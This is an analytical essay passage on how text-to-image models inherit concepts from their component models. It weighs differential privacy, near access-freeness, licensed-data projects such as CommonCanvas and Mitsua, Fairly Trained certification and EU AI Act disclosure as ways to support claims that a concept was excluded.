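A model's name is not enough to identify the earlier models it depends on. Photoroom's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* describes a PRX-1.2B trained on images compressed by FLUX's autoencoder, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* says the software downloads a separate autoencoder when it loads the public PRX models. The code in Photoroom's *PRX* lets a developer choose T5, T5Gemma or Qwen3 as the text encoder and choose between two kinds of autoencoder. felfri's model card *Dose-Response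 C0* lists the autoencoder as "Identity (no compression)", meaning there is none. A claim about "PRX-1.2B" could therefore be true of one of these models and false of another.

The records for this one experiment don't fully agree either. In felfri's card, C0 is the version with 0% unsafe images and the batch size is 1,024. In the published study, C0 is the unmodified collection, the 0% version is C1 and the batch size is 256, which anonym371's *Dose-Response C1 (8M-0%) (Seed 789)* confirms. Someone who downloaded "C0" by its label could get either the filtered or the unfiltered model. The identity of REPA's teacher is also partly a guess, based on the "REPA-v3" listed in felfri's card and the use of DINOv3 in the matching recipe that Photoroom published on Hugging Face.

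An ancestor that trained on a concept doesn't necessarily pass much of it on. The text encoder sends up to 256 vectors to the denoiser for every prompt, in training and afterwards. LlavaGuard gave one yes or no per image. It flagged 1.2% of 7.94 million images, and a list of which ones would take up about 94 kilobytes in the most compact code, since

$$7.94\text{ million} \times \left[-0.0121\log_2 0.0121 - 0.9879\log_2 0.9879\right] \approx 750{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

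The filter contributes kilobytes of data identifying which pictures to leave out, so it is unlikely to introduce the concept. Strict exclusion still counts both the filter and the text encoder as ancestors. To make a workable promise of exclusion, a developer has to specify which kinds of ancestor count, based on evidence about what each kind can transmit.

### Differential privacy with a public starting point

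Privacy researchers have already faced the problem of a guarantee that covers one dataset while another, larger one stays outside it. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the result. A randomized training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible results,

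$$\Pr[A(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O] + \delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding someone's photograph to the data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. Training methods achieve this by capping each example's effect on an update and adding random noise. The noise harms quality, so developers often start with a model that someone else trained on public data, then fine-tune it on the sensitive data using these methods. If $P$ is the public data, the resulting model is $A(P, D)$, and the inequality compares it with $A(P, D')$. $P$ is the same in both, so the inequality doesn't protect anyone whose data is in $P$.

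Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, argue that the lack of a privacy guarantee for pretraining data is a serious gap. Web data is public in the sense that a program can download it, but the people it describes may have posted it for another purpose, or someone else may have posted it without their permission. A model can memorize such data and repeat it. If the developer then describes the finished model as private, users can't tell from that description that the guarantee covers only the people in the fine-tuning data.

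They raise two further objections. Tests of this approach often use a private task that closely resembles the public data, so the results may exaggerate how well it would work on, say, medical records. The large pretrained models that give the best results may also be too big for users to run themselves. Users would then have to send their data to a company's servers, where they could lose more privacy than the training method gave them.

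A denoiser could learn from private photographs with a strong privacy guarantee while its frozen CLIP encoder had learned from web pictures of the same people. The proof would be correct but would cover only the denoiser's training data, much as filtering one component's data doesn't remove the concept from the others.

Differential privacy is also the wrong tool for removing a concept, even if it covers every component, because it is designed to let a model learn what many examples have in common. It limits how much one example can change the probability of any training outcome to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, but for a group of $k$ examples that limit grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Verma and colleagues estimated that a generator needs a few hundred images to imitate a face. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 250 images, the limit is about $10^{108}$, which is too large to provide any useful guarantee.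 Reducing it to 2 would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.003, far below the values of 1 to 10 that developers commonly use.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a guarantee about outputs instead. Copyright disputes often turn on whether someone had access to a work, so they compare a model with one that never had access. For a protected work $C$, let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model trained without it. A model $m$ is $k$-near access-free on a prompt $p$ if, for every protected work $C$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

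$$m(E \mid p) \le 2^{k}\;\text{safe}_C(E \mid p).$$

If $E$ is the set of near-copies of $C$, the model can produce one at most $2^k$ times as often as a model that never trained on $C$. The guarantee is relative to that model, which might itself produce something similar by composition or by luck.

One of their constructions splits the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each. Call these models $q_1$ and $q_2$. The combined model is

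$$m(x\mid p) = \frac{\min\{q_1(x\mid p),\, q_2(x\mid p)\}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An output is likely only if both models find it likely, and at least one of them never trained on the work. Suppose $q_1$ copies a certain picture 60% of the time and otherwise draws a generic scene, while $q_2$ copies the picture 0.01% of the time and otherwise draws the same scene. The minimum is 0.0001 for the copy and 0.4 for the scene, so $Z$ is 0.4001 and the combined model copies the picture 0.025% of the time.

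In a system assembled from parts, the proof requires that $q_2$ had no access to the work. If both models share a frozen encoder that was trained on the work, neither qualifies as $\text{safe}_C$. The developer would also have to split the training data of the encoder and every other relevant ancestor. The construction also fails for anything that appears in both halves. A developer can put a single painting in one half, but nudity or children would appear in both unless a detector sorted the whole collection, and a detector accurate enough to do that could remove them instead.

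*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that a model can meet the definition of near access-freeness and still allow verbatim copying. For example, a model could answer the prompt "bit 1" with the first bit of a protected file, "bit 2" with the second, and so on. A model without access to the file would guess each bit correctly half the time, so the first model is only twice as likely to give the right answer, and $k = 1$ for every prompt. Because the guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, it doesn't stop a user from getting the whole file by asking for every bit.

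Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* that not all copying is infringement, so a rule that treats a measurable trace of a work as a violation could forbid lawful uses. For filtered concepts, it still seems worth keeping a guarantee that compares the system with a reference system never exposed to the concept, because the comparison separates what a component leaked from what any capable system would compose. Such reference systems are rare.

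### Licensed pictures with borrowed parts

Developers who want to respect artists' rights have made the most detailed public claims about clean training data. They promise that they have permission to use the data, which doesn't restrict its content because a licensed photograph can show anything. But they face the same difficulty when they use components that others trained.

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on about 67 million photographs with Creative Commons licenses, excluding those whose licenses forbid adaptations. About 26 million of the photographs also allow commercial use. The captions came from BLIP-2, which had trained on LAION-400M, a web collection whose pictures are mostly not licensed for this use. BLIP-2 also contains a frozen vision encoder and language model that were trained separately.

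Gokaslan and colleagues defend this by pointing to how little information a caption carries. BLIP-2 might caption a picture of the cartoon dog Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". A generator trained on such captions draws a dog that fits the words but doesn't look like Snoopy. The generator never has access to the pictures that BLIP-2 learned from, and US copyright often doesn't protect short phrases, so even a caption copied word for word from LAION would probably be less of a legal problem than a copied picture.

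This argument is reasonable for the captioner, but it doesn't cover the text encoder. The larger CommonCanvas model uses Stable Diffusion 2's text encoder, according to its supplement. That encoder, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION captions, which include the name Snoopy. It may therefore place "Snoopy" close to "black and white cartoon dog" and restore a link that the captioner dropped, much as Stable Diffusion's encoder linked two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's name.

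The published examples suggest that this does not always happen. For "an image of elsa from frozen", Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognizable Elsa and the small commercial CommonCanvas model did not. For "the lion king", Stable Diffusion 2 drew similar characters and a misshapen Disney logo, which CommonCanvas also failed to reproduce. These are two hand-picked prompts, and Elsa's exact design may be as hard to assemble from other pictures as Sprigatito's. But in both cases the encoder had very likely learned the name, and the denoiser still couldn't draw what it referred to.

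### Mitsua's attempt to borrow nothing

The developer of the models made for Elan Mitsua, a Japanese virtual performer, gradually replaced their borrowed parts. Mitsua Diffusion CC0 took its text encoder and autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained only the denoiser from scratch, according to PromptLayer's *mitsua-diffusion-cc0*. Its 2023 successor still used a pretrained text encoder, OpenCLIP-ViT/H (PromptLayer, *mitsua-diffusion-one*), which had learned from two billion web images. The successor's description, quoted by Willison in *mitsua-diffusion-one*, said it was "trained from scratch" on public-domain or permitted images, which was true only of the part that generates images.

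Mitsua Likes, from December 2024, goes further. Automaton reports that it was built without existing AI models or AI-generated data. The ELAN MITSUA Project's *Mitsua Likes Attribution NonCommercial License* lists a text encoder, a denoiser, an autoencoder and a model that measures similarity. The license lets users modify the text encoder freely but requires permission to modify the other parts. A user could therefore train names into the component that interprets them, although this would not train the denoiser on any new pictures.

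The project has also trained a CLIP model, described in ELAN MITSUA Project's *Mitsua Japanese CLIP ViT-B-16*, and rejects several practices that other "ethically sourced" projects accept. PD12M, for example, pairs 12.4 million public-domain images with synthetic captions, as Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) explains. The Mitsua team used neither synthetic captions nor a model that scores how attractive a picture is, and it refused to use OpenAI's CLIP to discard pictures that match their captions poorly. It regards all of these steps as "knowledge leakage of copyrighted works", which implies that a model can pass on what it learned even if it only chooses which pictures to keep.

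To avoid building on such models, the team first trained the image encoder on a million fractals computed from formulas, then trained the whole model on about 30 million images. They blurred faces and filtered the text with a list of 146,041 words, including the names of artists, celebrities and fictional characters. For translations and extra tags, they used models they had trained on open or permitted data.

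The one remaining exception is the detector the team used to exclude AI-generated pictures from contributors' submissions. The model's documentation does not identify the detector's training data, but such detectors normally have to learn from AI-generated pictures. This one was used only to leave pictures out, so it probably matters very little, but by the team's own strict standard it should count.

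The loss of accuracy from strictness varied by subject. In tests of matching pictures to Japanese labels, the Mitsua model scored 29.7% on 101 types of food, compared with 77.6% for a multilingual Google model, and 70.7% against 92.8% on flowers. On ten landmarks the two were about even, at 76.9% and 76.2%. Mitsua beat another Japanese CLIP model, trained on a web collection of about 12 million images, in all four tests. Its gap to Google's model may therefore come more from the amount of data than from not borrowing from other models. Training took only about 400 hours on H100 processors, so the scarcity of permitted images is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power.

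### Certification and disclosure

The nonprofit Fairly Trained certifies generative models whose developers had permission to use their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all the data to come under a contract, carry a suitable open license, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. The same requirements apply to any third-party or open model the developer uses and to any model that generated synthetic data. These rules come close to requiring exclusion across the ancestry. PRX-1.2B would fail because of FLUX and Midjourney alone, and CommonCanvas presumably would because of BLIP-2 and OpenCLIP. Mitsua Likes has the certification, according to Automaton.

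Few developers can meet this standard for a whole system, and Fairly Trained also certifies individual models. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* gives an image generator's U-Net, text encoder and autoencoder as examples. A company that certifies only some of its models receives a different badge and must tell users which parts the certificate covers. The first two companies to receive this badge, Jen and Kits AI, make audio tools. An equivalent label for a filtered generator might state that the denoiser's training data excluded nudity but the text encoder's did not.

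Fairly Trained's certificate depends largely on what companies report. They submit a written account of their data, pay between $650 and $6,500 for the first year depending on revenue, and are re-evaluated every year. Fees of that size suggest a review of documents rather than an inspection of millions of files. Fairly Trained says in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that if a company's practices change, it expects the company to report this and will then withdraw the certificate.

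The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure rather than permission. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. A provider that has modified another general-purpose model must name it and link to its summary where one exists. Providers must also name any general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic training data. Applied to PRX-1.2B, these rules would require naming FLUX and Midjourney. They apply less clearly to the frozen T5Gemma, because the developers used it without modifying it and it generated none of the training data. The same is true of the vision models used in the losses and the classifier that filtered the images.

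The summary is also too coarse to show that a concept was excluded. For data scraped from the web, most providers list only the largest tenth of domains by volume, which can't show whether the concept appears in the rest. The summary requirement may not cover small models at all. The Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations. A rough estimate for PRX-1.2B is $10^{20}$, assuming six operations per parameter per token, about 512 tokens per image and 25.6 million images.

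### Judging the parts and testing the whole

The case for judging each component is strongest when the promise is about what data developers used. An artist who refused permission has a complaint if a developer used the work, even if the system never draws anything like it, and testing the system can't establish whether the work was used. Training data records are also the only direct evidence where tests would be illegal, as with CSAM. And because developers reuse components, one careful audit of a text encoder or an autoencoder would serve every system built on it. This is a good reason to ask the makers of widely used encoders for better documentation, even if each developer who adopts one can do little about its data.

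Users receive pictures from the assembled system, and records of its parts predict those pictures poorly. In the experiments with PRX-1.2B, the other classifiers rated the web photographs cleaner than the synthetic pictures, yet the photographs led to more unsafe output. Safe-CLIP would fail any test of exclusion because it began as an ordinary CLIP, but it reduced unsafe output more than filtering did. Choosing components by the cleanliness of their data would therefore have ruled out the most effective safeguard in the study. Testing the whole system also catches unsafe output that arises through composition, which no single component causes.

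A test result applies only to the exact configuration tested. Swapping the encoder, fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless pictures or attaching CLIP guidance produces an untested system. A company that runs its own service can repeat the tests after every change and withdraw a version that fails. A developer that releases the weights can't, so before the release it has to test the changes users are likely to make, including fine-tuning on the filtered concept where that is lawful.

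The developer can best combine the two kinds of evidence by using the list of ancestors to plan the tests. If the text encoder learned the concept, testers should try synonyms, descriptions and vectors found by search, as well as the concept's name. If a matching image encoder is public, they should try using it to guide generation. If an unfiltered model wrote the captions, they should search the captions for descriptions of the concept. The published claim can then list the exact files, the attacks and the number of attempts, the judge and its error rate, and the ancestors whose data nobody could check.
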